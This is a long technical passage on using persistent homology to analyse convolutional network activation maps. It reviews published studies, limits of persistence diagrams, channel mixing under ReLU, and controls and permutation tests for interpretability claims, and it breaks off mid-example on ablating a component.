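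Abousamra and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only the weight on the topological penalty. They divided each test photograph into 64 cells and added up the counting errors. The error was 114 with no topological penalty, 109 with a weight of 0.5, 104 with weights of 1 and 1.5, and 107 with a weight of 2, so the penalty reduced the error by up to 9%. The improvement also depended on using small patches. The error was about 105 with patches 50 pixels wide, but 114 with patches 150 pixels wide, no better than without the penalty, evidently because a correct count over a large area gives little information about where people are.

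The method uses persistence only during training. After that, it thresholds the network's output at 0.5 and takes the centre of each connected region as a person. The study therefore supports persistence as a training signal for separating neighbouring peaks, but it provides no evidence that analysing a finished map with persistence works better than thresholding it.

### Choosing a threshold for defects

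*Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation via Topology-Aware Optimal Transport Chaining* (Zia, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses persistence to interpret a finished anomaly map. In industrial inspection, the paper's subject, a detector trained only on faultless products gives every pixel of a new image an anomaly score from 0 to 1. Someone then has to decide which scores are high enough to count as a defect.

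TopoOT computes components and holes in both the sublevel and superlevel filtrations. It matches the diagrams from different thresholds and directions with optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points in a way that keeps paired points as close together as possible overall. A feature scores well if it has a long lifetime and a close, strong match in another diagram. TopoOT turns the best feature into a provisional mask and uses it to train a small extra network on that one image. This network produces the final mask.

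The table compares TopoOT with a fixed rule that puts the threshold a set number of standard deviations above the mean score, and with TTT4AS, an earlier method that also trains on each test image. F1 combines precision (the share of marked pixels that are defective) with recall (the share of defective pixels that are marked), and its maximum is 1.

| Dataset and detector | Fixed rule | TTT4AS | TopoOT |
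|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, PatchCore | 0.136 | 0.382 | 0.522 |
| MVTec AD, PaDiM | 0.354 | 0.318 | 0.559 |
| VisA, Dinomaly | 0.339 | 0.267 | 0.464 |
| Real-IAD, Dinomaly | 0.317 | 0.229 | 0.442 |
| MVTec 3D-AD, M3DM | 0.245 | 0.468 | 0.490 |

These gains are large in most rows, but the topology contributes less to them than the description suggests. To turn a feature into a mask, Zia and colleagues mark every pixel whose score exceeds the feature's death value, less a small margin. The feature therefore only sets a threshold for the image, and the mask can include pixels outside the feature's own region. For example, the first map in this report has a ring of strong responses and a lesser peak, which is a component that dies at 2. Selecting that peak would mark everything above 2, including the whole ring.

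The same definition explains why they usually got a better mask from one feature than from several. A pixel that exceeds any one of several thresholds exceeds the lowest of them, so adding features can only lower the threshold, which marks more pixels. In their results, adding features raised recall slightly but lowered precision, which they attributed instead to small and fragmented components.

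It may also explain why the two directions behaved differently. In the sublevel filtration the lesser peak is a hole that dies at 5 instead of 2, so the superlevel version gives a larger mask of the same peak. In line with this, superlevel features alone had higher recall and lower precision than sublevel features alone for all three detectors in the main ablation. With the CMM detector, superlevel features had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.085, while sublevel features had a recall of 0.455 and a precision of 0.41. Combining the two directions raised F1 to 0.47. Zia and colleagues see this as two complementary views of the structure, but a compromise between a low and a high threshold could have a similar effect.

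Without any topology, PatchCore's scores ranked defective pixels above normal ones 98% of the time. The main remaining task was to choose a good threshold for each image, and TopoOT does this better than the two alternatives in the table. This comparison does not show whether TopoOT also does better than an ordinary rule that adapts to each image, such as one based on the histogram of scores.

### Feeding a diagram back into the network

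Adame, Nunez and colleagues (2025), in *Topo-VM-UNetV2*, trained a network to outline polyps, small growths in the bowel, in camera images. They then used the topology of its output to improve a second network's outlines. They computed the sublevel diagram of the first network's probability map and kept the half of the features with the longest lifetimes. They assigned each lifetime to the feature's birth pixels and applied a sigmoid to get a map of weights. The second network, which had almost the same design, multiplied its hidden channels by these weights.

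An initial prediction could help the second network even without topological information. Adame and colleagues therefore also fed back the probability map itself, without computing a persistence diagram. The table gives the Dice scores on five datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | No feedback | Probability map | Topological map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG | 90.75% | 90.77% | 91.95% |
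| ClinicDB | 90.07% | 91.04% | 91.83% |
| ColonDB | 77.29% | 78.09% | 79.00% |
| ETIS | 72.39% | 72.31% | 75.68% |
| CVC-300 | 87.14% | 87.21% | 89.39% |

The topological map was better in every row, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. This is the most direct comparison of a map with its own persistence in any of these studies. The paper does not report the spread across runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

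The method selects every pixel whose value is very close to the birth value, wherever it is in the image, which complicates the interpretation. If the probabilities in a 256 by 256 image are stored at 256 levels, an average of 256 pixels share each level. The weights would then fall along contour lines of the probability map as well as on the true birth pixels. Adame and colleagues observe that the topological maps emphasise the boundaries between tissues, while the raw maps emphasise the centres of likely polyps. Weights along contour lines would emphasise boundaries in this way, and an ordinary edge detector might too.

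Salla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TopoFuse*, go further and edit the output until it has the desired topology. They work with three-dimensional electron microscope images of cells, and the network's output often breaks a membrane into pieces. A separate part of the network predicts how many components and enclosed cavities there should be. The program compares this target with the current diagram and changes the output at the critical voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of critical pixels) of features that do not match. It repeats these steps up to five times.

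Compared with the best method that only penalises topological errors in training, TopoFuse reduced errors in the Betti numbers by 54% and raised the Dice score by 4.6 points. It typically changed about 3% of the voxels, and it failed to reach its target in 4% of the volumes. The Betti error fell partly because the procedure edits the output to match a predicted count. The higher Dice score is more informative because the procedure does not directly optimise it, though TopoFuse's different encoder and other new parts may also have contributed.

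### Whether holes add anything

Almost all the evidence so far is about peaks. Vo and colleagues, Abousamra and colleagues, and Yeganeh and colleagues compute only components. Salla and colleagues add enclosed cavities but leave out loops, which take too long to compute in three dimensions. Adame and colleagues use both components and holes but do not test them separately. In their main ablation, Zia and colleagues test the two directions of the filtration separately, but not components and holes.

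The polyp study used a sublevel filtration, so its holes (H1) largely describe peaks of probability and may not capture rings. It also put no frame around the map, so a polyp whose peak lies on the edge of the image may not produce a hole.

The retinal experiments provide a little indirect evidence. The layer that uses only components also reduced the error in holes, from 2.7 to 2.1, so a network can get holes right more often without any information about them. But when Yeganeh and colleagues added the layer to one version of SCOPE, a network designed for retinal vessels, the error in holes rose from 1.6 to 2.1 while the error in components fell. Retinal vessels also form few loops. On images of nerve tissue, which have many, the error in holes was 7.9 with the topological layer and 8.9 with deformable convolution, each with a standard deviation of about 3.

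None of these experiments tests whether a ring of strong activation in a hidden channel corresponds to a ring-shaped object in the photograph. For the bicycle wheel, the evidence covers only the peaks along its rim.

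## What a diagram cannot distinguish

Better experiments could test whether a hole in a hidden-layer map matches a wheel in the photograph, but other limits would remain even with perfect data. Very different activation maps can have the same persistence diagram. A network can also often hold the same information with its channels mixed differently, even though the channels' diagrams change.

### Different maps with equal diagrams

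The map on the right is the mirror image of the 3 by 5 map used earlier:

```
1  2  1  8  0        0  8  1  2  1
2  9  2  8  3        3  8  2  9  2
1  2  1  8  4        4  8  1  2  1
```

Every cell keeps its neighbours, so every component and hole appears and disappears at the same value as before. Two channels can therefore have equal diagrams even if one responds to the left eye in a portrait and the other to the right.

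Different maps can have the same diagram because stretching or bending the surface on which a function is defined, without tearing or gluing it, leaves the diagram unchanged (Oudot and Solomon, 2018, *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence*). For example, the superlevel diagram of a 28 by 28 map of zeros with a single 9 has one component, born at 9, wherever the 9 is, so 784 different maps share it. Replacing the 9 with a large block of 9s, a thin line or a spiral also leaves the diagram unchanged, as long as the region is in one piece and has no hole.

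A diagram doesn't show how its features fit together either:

```
9  9  9  0  9  9  9        9  9  9  9  9  0  9
9  0  9  0  9  0  9        9  0  9  0  9  0  0
9  9  9  0  9  9  9        9  9  9  9  9  0  0
```

The left map has two separate rings, and the right one has a figure of eight and a dot. In the superlevel filtration, both have the components (9, never) and (9, 0) and two holes at (9, 0). Their sublevel diagrams also match. The diagrams list components and holes separately and do not record which component surrounds each hole.

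Summaries of a diagram lose still more information. For example, two components that last from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3 have the same Betti curve as two that last from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 2. *Counting Barcodes with the same Betti Curve* (2026) studies this ambiguity in general.

Mathematicians can describe all the functions on a line segment that share a given diagram, but Oudot and Solomon call this a hard, open problem in most other settings. Saving the critical pixels along with the diagram restores some of the lost positions, although a small change in the map can change which pixels are critical.

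### Geometry from other filtrations

Filtering by activation value discards position and size, but other filtrations keep some of this information. In *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022) tested persistent homology on three tasks with artificial shapes: counting holes, measuring curvature and recognising convexity.

For the first task, they sampled point clouds from 20 shapes with up to nine holes and filtered the clouds by a distance that gives less weight to outliers. A classifier that used the hole diagrams counted the holes correctly in every test cloud. PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds, did equally well on the original test clouds, but its accuracy fell to 20% when they shifted the clouds.

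Curvature is a harder test because discs of any curvature have one component and no hole. The team used discs with curvatures between −2 (saddle-shaped) and 2 (spherical), sampled 500 points from each, and built a Vietoris-Rips filtration from distances along the surface. The component lifetimes predicted the curvature with a mean squared error of 0.06, while always guessing 0 would give about 1.33. With only the ten longest lifetimes, the error rose to 0.21, so much of the information was in the shorter ones.

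A shape is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. To detect convexity, Turkeš and colleagues introduced the tubular filtration, which adds the parts of a shape in order of their distance from a chosen line. They proved that a shape is convex exactly when this filtration has only one component for every line. The part of a convex shape within a given distance of a line is itself convex, so it is in one piece. If the shape is not convex, it has two points with a gap between them, and the part of the shape close to the line through those points is in separate pieces, which can join only farther from the line.

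In the experiment, the researchers placed each shape on a 20 by 20 grid and built a cubical complex. For each of nine lines, they took the second-longest component lifetime, then kept only the largest of the nine values. The regular shapes in the table are triangles, squares, pentagons, circles and dented versions of these.

| Training shapes | Test shapes | Persistent homology | PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|
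| Regular | Regular | 100% | 100% |
| Random | Random | 85% | 57% |
| Regular | Random | 78% | 52% |
| Random | Regular | 96% | 54% |

PointNet had only 400 training examples, which may explain its low scores. Persistent homology failed on shallow dents and on dents that the nine lines missed.

These results don't carry over to ordinary diagrams of activation maps. The filtrations for curvature and convexity use distances between points or from a line, while an activation map's filtration uses the map's cell values. Turkeš and colleagues suggest filtering by pixel values when a circle, a dented circle and a square should count as the same.

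One could combine the two approaches by thresholding an activation map and then filtering the remaining region by position. Thresholding the 3 by 5 map at 9 leaves a cell in column 2, and thresholding its mirror image leaves one in column 4. If cells enter in order of column number, the component is born at 2 in the first case and at 4 in the second, so the diagrams differ. But this requires choosing a threshold, which persistent homology was meant to avoid.

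### When many filters determine an image

Solomon and Bendich prove that the diagrams of an image under a rich enough family of filters can determine the image completely. Their theorem concerns the following collection of diagrams. Fix the size of the image, the size of the filter and the stride, which is k₁ cells in one direction and k₂ in the other. Consider every possible filter of that size whose squared weights add up to 1. For each one, convolve the image with the filter and compute the sublevel diagram in the V-construction. If

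k₁ × k₂ ≥ 2^(m+1) − 1

where m is the dimension of the complex, then two generic images with the same diagram for every filter are the same image.

A complex with vertices, edges and squares has dimension 2, so the bound is 7. A stride of 3 in both directions gives 9, which meets the bound, while a stride of 2 gives only 4. For an input with n channels, the lemma behind the theorem multiplies the left side by n, so a hidden layer with 64 incoming maps meets the bound even at a stride of 1.

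The proof treats each patch under the filter as a point, so a 5 by 5 patch, which has 25 numbers, is a point in 25-dimensional space. The filter's output is the height of that point in the direction given by the weights. Joining the points of neighbouring patches gives a surface, and using every filter measures its height in every direction. By an earlier theorem, the diagrams from all directions determine the surface. The bound on the stride ensures that, for a generic image, the surface does not cross itself.

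"Generic" means that exceptions exist but an arbitrarily small change to the image can remove them. Some exceptions are common in practice. The proof requires different placements of the filter to cover different patches, but an image of a handwritten digit on a blank background has many identical patches.

The theorem also seems to need the filter to be larger than the stride, a condition that its statement leaves out. Suppose an image consists of two 3 by 3 tiles side by side, and the filter is 3 by 3 with a stride of 3. The output has one cell for each tile. Swapping the tiles swaps these two cells whatever the filter, so the original and swapped images always have the same diagram, even though the stride meets the bound. If the filter is larger than the stride, its placements overlap and neighbouring patches must agree on the pixels they share, which rules out such swaps for generic images.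 The placements must also cover every pixel.

A trained layer does not necessarily meet the theorem's conditions, mainly because it has a fixed, finite set of filters. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters with 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights each. For filters of this size, the theorem uses every direction in a 147-dimensional space. Solomon and Bendich show that one can ignore filters that give zero on every patch of the images under comparison. This reduces the number of dimensions, but infinitely many filters usually remain.

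Finitely many directions can be enough if they are chosen for the shape in question. Oudot and Solomon describe methods of this kind, which use the diagrams computed so far to choose the next directions. A trained network, however, applies the same filters to every image. If those filters are all symmetric from left to right, as ordinary blurring and sharpening filters are, then mirroring the image mirrors every map (with a stride of 1) and changes no diagram, no matter how many such filters there are.

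The theorem also concerns a filter's direct output, before ReLU. Solomon and Bendich's experiments do not meet its conditions because they used single-channel images, a stride of 1, the T-construction and at most 25 random filters. Their good classification results show that a few filters can provide useful features, but not that those features determine the image.

### The same information in different channels

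Even a complete record of each map would depend on how the network divides its information among channels. Suppose two channels, A and B, each respond at one place along a row of five cells. A network could instead store the sum and difference of A and B. The table gives the superlevel components.

| Map | Values | Components |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 | (3, never) |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 3, 0 | (3, never) |
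| A + B | 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 | (3, never), (3, 0) |
| A − B | 0, 3, 0, −3, 0 | (3, never), (0, −3) |

In A − B, the second component is the last cell, which the −3 separates from the rest of the row.

A following linear layer can recover the original channels from the two mixtures, because A is half their sum and B is half their difference. A layer that computed 5A + B can instead compute 3(A + B) + 2(A − B) and get the same result for every image. The mixtures therefore carry the same information as A and B, but their diagrams differ. If we count the component that never dies as ending at the lowest value in its map, the total persistence is 6 for A and B together and 15 for the two mixtures. Dividing the mixtures by √2 makes the change a pure rotation and reflection, but their total persistence is still about 10.6.

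Brown, Vyas and Bansal point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) that in a network without non-linear functions, the next layer can undo any rotation of the channels. A single channel and its diagram could then represent anything.

### How ReLU limits the mixing

ReLU acts on each channel separately, so it makes most mixtures of channels impossible to undo. Suppose channels A and B have the values 1 and 2 in one cell and 0 and 3 in another. A + B is 3 in both cells, while A − B is −1 in the first and −3 in the second. ReLU turns both negative values into 0, which leaves both cells with the values 3 and 0, so no later layer can distinguish them.

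In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed that if a linear change before ReLU is equivalent to some linear change after it for every input, it can only reorder the channels and multiply them by positive numbers. Neither reordering nor positive scaling creates or merges peaks. Single channels are therefore less arbitrary in a ReLU layer than in a linear one.

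Experiments support this. Brown and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each layer in turn, starting with the first, they rotated the channels before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the others. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as when the same layers were frozen at random weights.

Rotation also makes channels harder to interpret. *Network Dissection* (2017) compares individual channels with a list of visual concepts. After a random rotation of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Some researchers had previously thought that single channels were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of them.

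Godfrey and colleagues repeated this test on ResNet-50 and on two networks without an activation function at the point they examined. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable channels in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the other two, which had far fewer to begin with. The argument for interpreting single channels is therefore much weaker where no ReLU or similar function follows.

This affects the 14 by 14 maps of a vision transformer, which take one entry from the list of numbers at each patch. Transformer layers add their results to a running list called the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives this stream as an example of a representation whose individual entries have no special status. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that some unusually large features line up with single entries, so the choice of entry may not be completely arbitrary. Still, a diagram from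 one entry of the residual stream needs more justification than one from a ReLU channel.

Even in ReLU layers, the restriction is weaker for channels that are usually positive together. If A is always greater than B, then A − B is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the mixture is reversible. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes that the most interpretable units are the ones active when the others are not. In its measurements, units that tended to be active along with the rest were less interpretable. It may therefore help to check how often a channel is active without the others before drawing strong conclusions from its diagram.

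ReLU also doesn't force separately trained networks to divide information in the same way. Brown and colleagues matched the channels of two networks one to one as closely as possible. Widening the networks hardly improved the correlation between matched channels, and in all but the narrowest networks this correlation was lower than that between two networks with random weights.

Godfrey and colleagues found more agreement by connecting the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers. A connection that could mix channels freely lost less accuracy, so one network probably uses a combination of channels to represent some of what the other represents in a single channel.

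A ring in one channel of one network is weak evidence that other networks trained on the same task have a similar channel. Comparisons are easier if the networks share their early layers. Brown and colleagues found that giving two networks the same frozen first two blocks made their later channels much more alike.

### Features spread over several channels

Some features may not appear in any single map. Suppose that four channels respond to different parts of a wheel's rim, as filters for edges in different directions would:

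```
3  3  3      0  0  0      0  0  0      0  0  0
0  0  0      0  0  3      0  0  0      3  0  0
0  0  0      0  0  0      3  3  3      0  0  0
```

Each superlevel diagram shows one component and no hole. The sum of the four maps is a closed ring, with a hole that lasts from threshold 3 to 0. The next layer can compute this sum with a single filter and respond to the whole wheel. ReLU leaves the sum unchanged because none of the values are negative. Someone who examined the four diagrams separately, or put all their points into one diagram, would find no sign of a ring.

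A layer can carry information about a ring even if no single channel contains a hole. Adding up all the channels doesn't always solve this, since the total can also contain shapes that no later filter uses. A researcher could instead look for a weighted sum of channels that represents a ring-shaped object, such as a wheel, and compute the diagram of that map.

A search for a weighted sum of activation maps that contains a hole can succeed too easily. If 49 of ResNet-50's 2,048 final maps for one photograph are linearly independent, any 7 by 7 pattern, including a ring, is some weighted sum of them. A hole in the combined map is therefore informative only if the researcher chose the weights using other images.

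## Testing a claim about what the network learned

Choosing the weights on other images prevents one kind of accidental finding, but there are many others. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. In its example, some internal values of an untrained BERT with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those values did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to rule out.

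The claim that training makes layer-4 maps topologically simpler is only an illustration here, and all the results given for it are invented.

### Turning the claim into a number

"Layer 4" could mean the end of the fourth block of VGG16, which gives 512 maps of 28 by 28 cells for each photograph. "Simpler" could mean fewer lasting components. For each map after ReLU, we compute the superlevel components in the V-construction and count those with a lifetime above half the channel's standard deviation. We treat the component of the highest peak as ending at the lowest value in the map. We measure the standard deviation on a separate set of photographs, and do so for each network because the scale of a channel is partly arbitrary. A channel that never responds has no standard deviation, so we give it a count of 0 and report the number of such channels with the results.

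Averaging over the 512 channels gives one number per photograph. If the claim is true, this number should be lower after training than it was with the network's starting weights.

The analyst should fix these choices before looking at the results. Two directions, two constructions, components or holes, five summaries and three cut-offs make 120 possible analyses, and about six of them would be significant at the 5% level even if training changed nothing.

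### The precedent of saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels thought to have influenced a network's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images, which was possible only by memorising the label for each image.

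The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel, passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. GradCAM, which combines the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps stayed the same even when every weight was random.

With two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers, although the rank correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero almost at once. (The correlation stayed higher when they ignored the signs of the values.) Someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. The features in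 a persistence diagram can likewise come from the photograph.

Later work revised both the methods and the check. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified some of the methods so that the outline largely disappears once the weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but that the outcome depends on the randomisation technique. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises starting the randomisation at the output. The check is still in use, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

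For activation maps, it is more informative to randomise layer 4 alone first, which shows how much its own filters contribute, and then the earlier layers as well. Starting from the output makes little sense, because layer 4's maps do not depend on later layers and stay the same until the randomisation reaches layer 4.

Passing such a check is also a low bar. A method that produced new random noise each time would pass.

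### Controls

Each control keeps some properties of the original maps and removes others.

| Control | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of the input image | the photograph | the feature was already in the picture |
| Same network, random weights | the architecture | the architecture is enough |
| Same network, trained on shuffled labels | the architecture, the images and the training procedure | the correct labels made no difference |
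| Cells of each map shuffled | all the values in the map | the range of values is enough |
| Same spatial spectrum, random phase | the smoothness of the map | smoothness is enough |
| Several training seeds | everything except the random starting weights and image order | one unusual training run |

In the illustration, both networks receive the same photographs, so the content of the photographs alone cannot explain the difference. The input diagram matters more for claims about differences between groups of images. If activation maps for bird photographs have fewer components than those for city streets, the reason may be that the bird photographs have fewer separate bright regions.

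*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) illustrates why the random-weight control is necessary. Bleher built complexes from the causal links between neurons in small networks whose task was to identify which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. The complexes of trained networks had up to 365 pieces, while those of networks he designed by hand for the same task had at most 23. But networks with random weights gave complexes similar in size to those of trained networks, and for one of the two designs, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than their trained counterparts. Bleher concludes that size does not show that the structure was learned. His complexes describe groups of neurons, but structure in the regions of an activation map could also be mistaken for a result of training.

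Shuffling the cells of a map keeps its mean, its maximum and its share of zeros. Neuroscientists use a similar control. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that compares the point-cloud persistence of brain recordings with that of shuffled recordings. For activation maps, however, shuffling is too weak a control, because almost any map made by a convolution is smoother than its shuffled version and has fewer separate peaks. If 10% of the cells in a 28 by 28 map are active and their values all differ, a shuffled version has about 65 separate peaks on average.

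A random-phase map is a harder test. The Fourier transform decomposes a map into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Keeping the amplitudes and randomising the phases gives a map that is as smooth as the original but has its peaks in other places.

The cell values also change. For example, the rows 4, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, −2 have the same amplitudes, but the first has three zeros and the second has none. This is a problem after ReLU, when most cells may be zero. It can be fixed by replacing the lowest value in the new map with the lowest value in the original, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on. This restores the original values but slightly alters the smoothness, so it helps to repeat both steps a few times.

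Training a network with several seeds shows how much the result varies between runs. Purvine and colleagues measured this variation with their 100 copies of ResNet-18. For each layer, they averaged the distances between its point cloud and those of the same layer in the other copies. They treated a distance as detectable only if it was larger than this average, because different starting weights could explain a smaller one.

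Suppose that ten pairs of networks, each before and after training, give these average numbers of lasting components per map. (The figures are invented.)

| Maps | Starting weights | Trained | Trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual maps | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Cells shuffled | 60 | 38 | 40 |
| Random phase, original values | 9.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The number of components falls by 4.0 with training, as the claim predicts. But it falls by 4.2 in the random-phase maps, which share only the values and the smoothness of the actual maps. Training has apparently made the maps smoother or emptier, which reduces the number of components. The number also falls by 3.7 when the network is trained on shuffled labels, so most of the effect does not require the network to learn what the photographs show. The claim is literally true here, but it would be misleading to say that the network has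 learned to merge the parts of an object into one region.

### Cheaper measures

A topological summary is worth computing only if it provides information that simpler measures of the same map miss. Four obvious ones are the mean activation, the share of zeros, the number of local maxima and the total variation, which is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring cells.

Some topological summaries are closely related to these measures. Without a lifetime cut-off, the number of superlevel components in the V-construction equals the number of local maxima, counting each plateau as one. For a row of non-negative values with a zero at each end, the total variation is twice the total persistence of the components. The row 0, 8, 7, 9, 0, 0, 5, 0 has lifetimes of 9, 1 and 5, for a total persistence of 15 and a total variation of 30. In two dimensions this relation does not hold, because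 total variation also depends on the length of a region's outline. On a background of zeros, a single cell of 3 and a 3 by 3 block of 3s both have a total persistence of 3, but their total variations are 12 and 36.

Lifetimes can still contain information that all four cheaper measures miss:

```
0  9  3  4  0
0  7  3  6  0
```

Both rows have a mean of 3.2, two zeros, two local maxima and a total variation of 20. But the components have lifetimes of 9 and 1 in the first row, and 7 and 3 in the second. If we count only components with lifetimes above 2, the first row has one and the second has two.

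To test whether this extra information is useful, one could try to predict something outside the map, such as whether the network classifies the photograph correctly. One predictor would use only the four measures that are easier to compute, and a second would also use the number of lasting components. Both would be tested on new photographs. If the second predictor is no better, the result is about smoothness or overall activity and does not need topology.

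Bleher compared his complexes with mean activations. In one of the hand-designed networks, the mean activations for adjacent quadrants were more alike than those for opposite quadrants, while his topological distance was the same for every pair. He correctly points out that the topological distance does not simply reflect the mean activations, but in this case the mean activations were more informative and take less computation.

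### Permutation tests

In the illustration, each photograph gives one number before training and one after. If training made no difference, each number would be equally likely to come from either network. The test therefore repeatedly swaps the two numbers at random within each pair and counts how often the total difference is at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose that for five photographs the number of components falls by 3, 1, 2, −1 and 2, a total of 7. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose the signs, and three of them give a total of at least 7, so the p-value is 3/32, or about 0.09. With more photographs there are too many combinations to check, so the test samples m of them at random. If k of these give a difference at least as large as the real one, then

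p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

The added 1 represents the real arrangement, so the p-value can never be zero.

Robinson and Turner (2013), in *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis*, developed a permutation test for whole diagrams. For two groups of diagrams, of sizes n₁ and n₂, they calculate

S = Σ over groups g of [1 / (2n_g(n_g − 1))] × Σ d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)²

where the inner sum covers all pairs of diagrams within a group and d is a distance between diagrams. S is small when the diagrams in each group resemble one another. The test shuffles the group labels and records how often S is as small as it was with the real labels.

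The test assumes that the diagrams are independent, but diagrams of the same photograph in two networks are not. Either the networks should receive different photographs, or the shuffling should swap labels only between the two diagrams of each photograph.

The choice of distance greatly affects how often the test detects a difference. Robinson and Turner sampled noisy points from a single circle and from two concentric circles close together, and tested whether the hole diagrams differed. The test detected the difference much less often with the bottleneck distance, which depends only on the largest shift, than with Wasserstein distances.

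In *Beyond the Lower-Star Filtration*, Abaa and Islambekov (2026) object that distances between diagrams are slow to compute and that S measures only the spread within groups, not the separation between them. They convert each diagram to a list of numbers and use the energy statistic, which compares distances between groups with distances within them. The conversion saves time, but the objection about separation matters only when the groups differ in size. Shuffling the labels does not change the sum of all pairwise distances, so when the groups are equal in size, a shuffle that makes them tighter also puts them further apart. The two statistics then give the same p-value if both use the same distances.

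Other versions of the test suit other experimental designs. *Functional Summaries of Persistence Diagrams* (2018) describes a test for a difference between two average curves, such as persistence landscapes. *Extending Hypothesis Testing with Persistence Homology to Three or More Groups* (2016) would allow a single test to compare trained, untrained and shuffled-label networks.

### Images, channels and seeds

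The 512,000 maps from a thousand photographs are not 512,000 independent observations. All the channels respond to the same photograph and share the earlier layers. If every two channels have a correlation of ρ, the average of c channels is only as precise as the average of

c / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 512 channels are worth about ten. Averaging over the channels first and treating each photograph as one observation avoids this problem. Several crops of the same photograph, or neighbouring frames of a video, should also count as one.

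Using more photographs can only show more reliably that one network changed. A claim about training in general concerns training runs, so each pair of networks counts as one observation. If the number of components falls in all ten pairs of the illustration, the one-sided p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. With five pairs the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and with four it is 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level however large the fall.

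### Testing 512 channels

Someone might instead test every channel of one network and report those that changed. With 512 channels tested at the 5% level, about 26 (0.05 × 512 = 25.6) would appear to have changed by chance alone. Anyone who looked only at those 26 could easily find an explanation that fits them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/512, or 1/10,240. The smallest possible p-value with m permutations is 1/(m + 1), so each channel needs at least 10,239 permutations. With exactly that many, a channel passes only if no permutation produces a difference as large as the real one. For a single test, 19 permutations are enough to reach 0.05.

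A less strict method is to put the channels on a common scale, then repeatedly swap the same photographs in all the channels at once, recording only the largest of the 512 differences each time. A channel passes if its real difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. This accounts for the correlation between channels and needs fewer permutations.

Robinson and Turner's example shows why correction matters. They ran 30 tests comparing brain recordings between adults diagnosed with ADHD and a control group, and between men and women. Three p-values were below 0.01, and the lowest was 0.00588. They note that much less than one false finding would be expected at that level. But none of the results meets the Bonferroni threshold for 30 tests, which is 0.00167.

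These data have another problem, which correcting for multiple tests would not fix. About a quarter of the control group were under 20, while the ADHD group included no children, and Robinson and Turner say they did not control for age. A permutation test can show that two groups differ, but not why. Trained and untrained networks likewise differ in many ways besides what they have learned about objects, including the scale of their activations and the number of silent channels.

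### Differences that a test cannot detect

*On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (Vishwanath, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2025) studies when topological summaries cannot tell two distributions apart. They let the number of points grow while the scale of the complex shrinks in step, so that the Betti numbers depend on how crowded the points are locally. They proved that the Betti numbers of two distributions behave the same way in the limit if the density at a randomly drawn point is distributed the same way under both.

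For example, suppose the points fill a square whose left half is three times as dense as its right half. Rearranging the dense and sparse areas into a chequerboard gives a very different distribution, but three quarters of the points still lie in dense areas. As the samples grow, the chance that a test based on Betti numbers detects the difference falls to its false-alarm rate, which is about 5% for a test with a 5% threshold.

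Vishwanath and colleagues add that topological summaries may still help with smaller samples or as a supplement to another test statistic. Their theorems don't cover grids of activations, but a test on persistence diagrams would still miss a mirror reflection of every activation map, however large the sample. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that training left the maps unchanged.

### Changing the map and measuring the output

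Finding a topological difference, even with good controls, does not show that the network uses it. Bailey (2026) makes the general point in *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* that topological descriptions alone do not identify causal mechanisms. To test whether a persistent component affects the output, a researcher can remove it from the activation map, run the rest of the network and measure the change.

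One can remove a component by lowering every cell of its peak to the level of its saddle. But any change to the map may affect the output, so the experiment also needs a change of equal size that leaves the components alone. Consider one row of a map:

```
original            0  9  9  9  0  5  0
component removed   0  9  9  9  0  0  0
control             0  9  9  4  0  5  0
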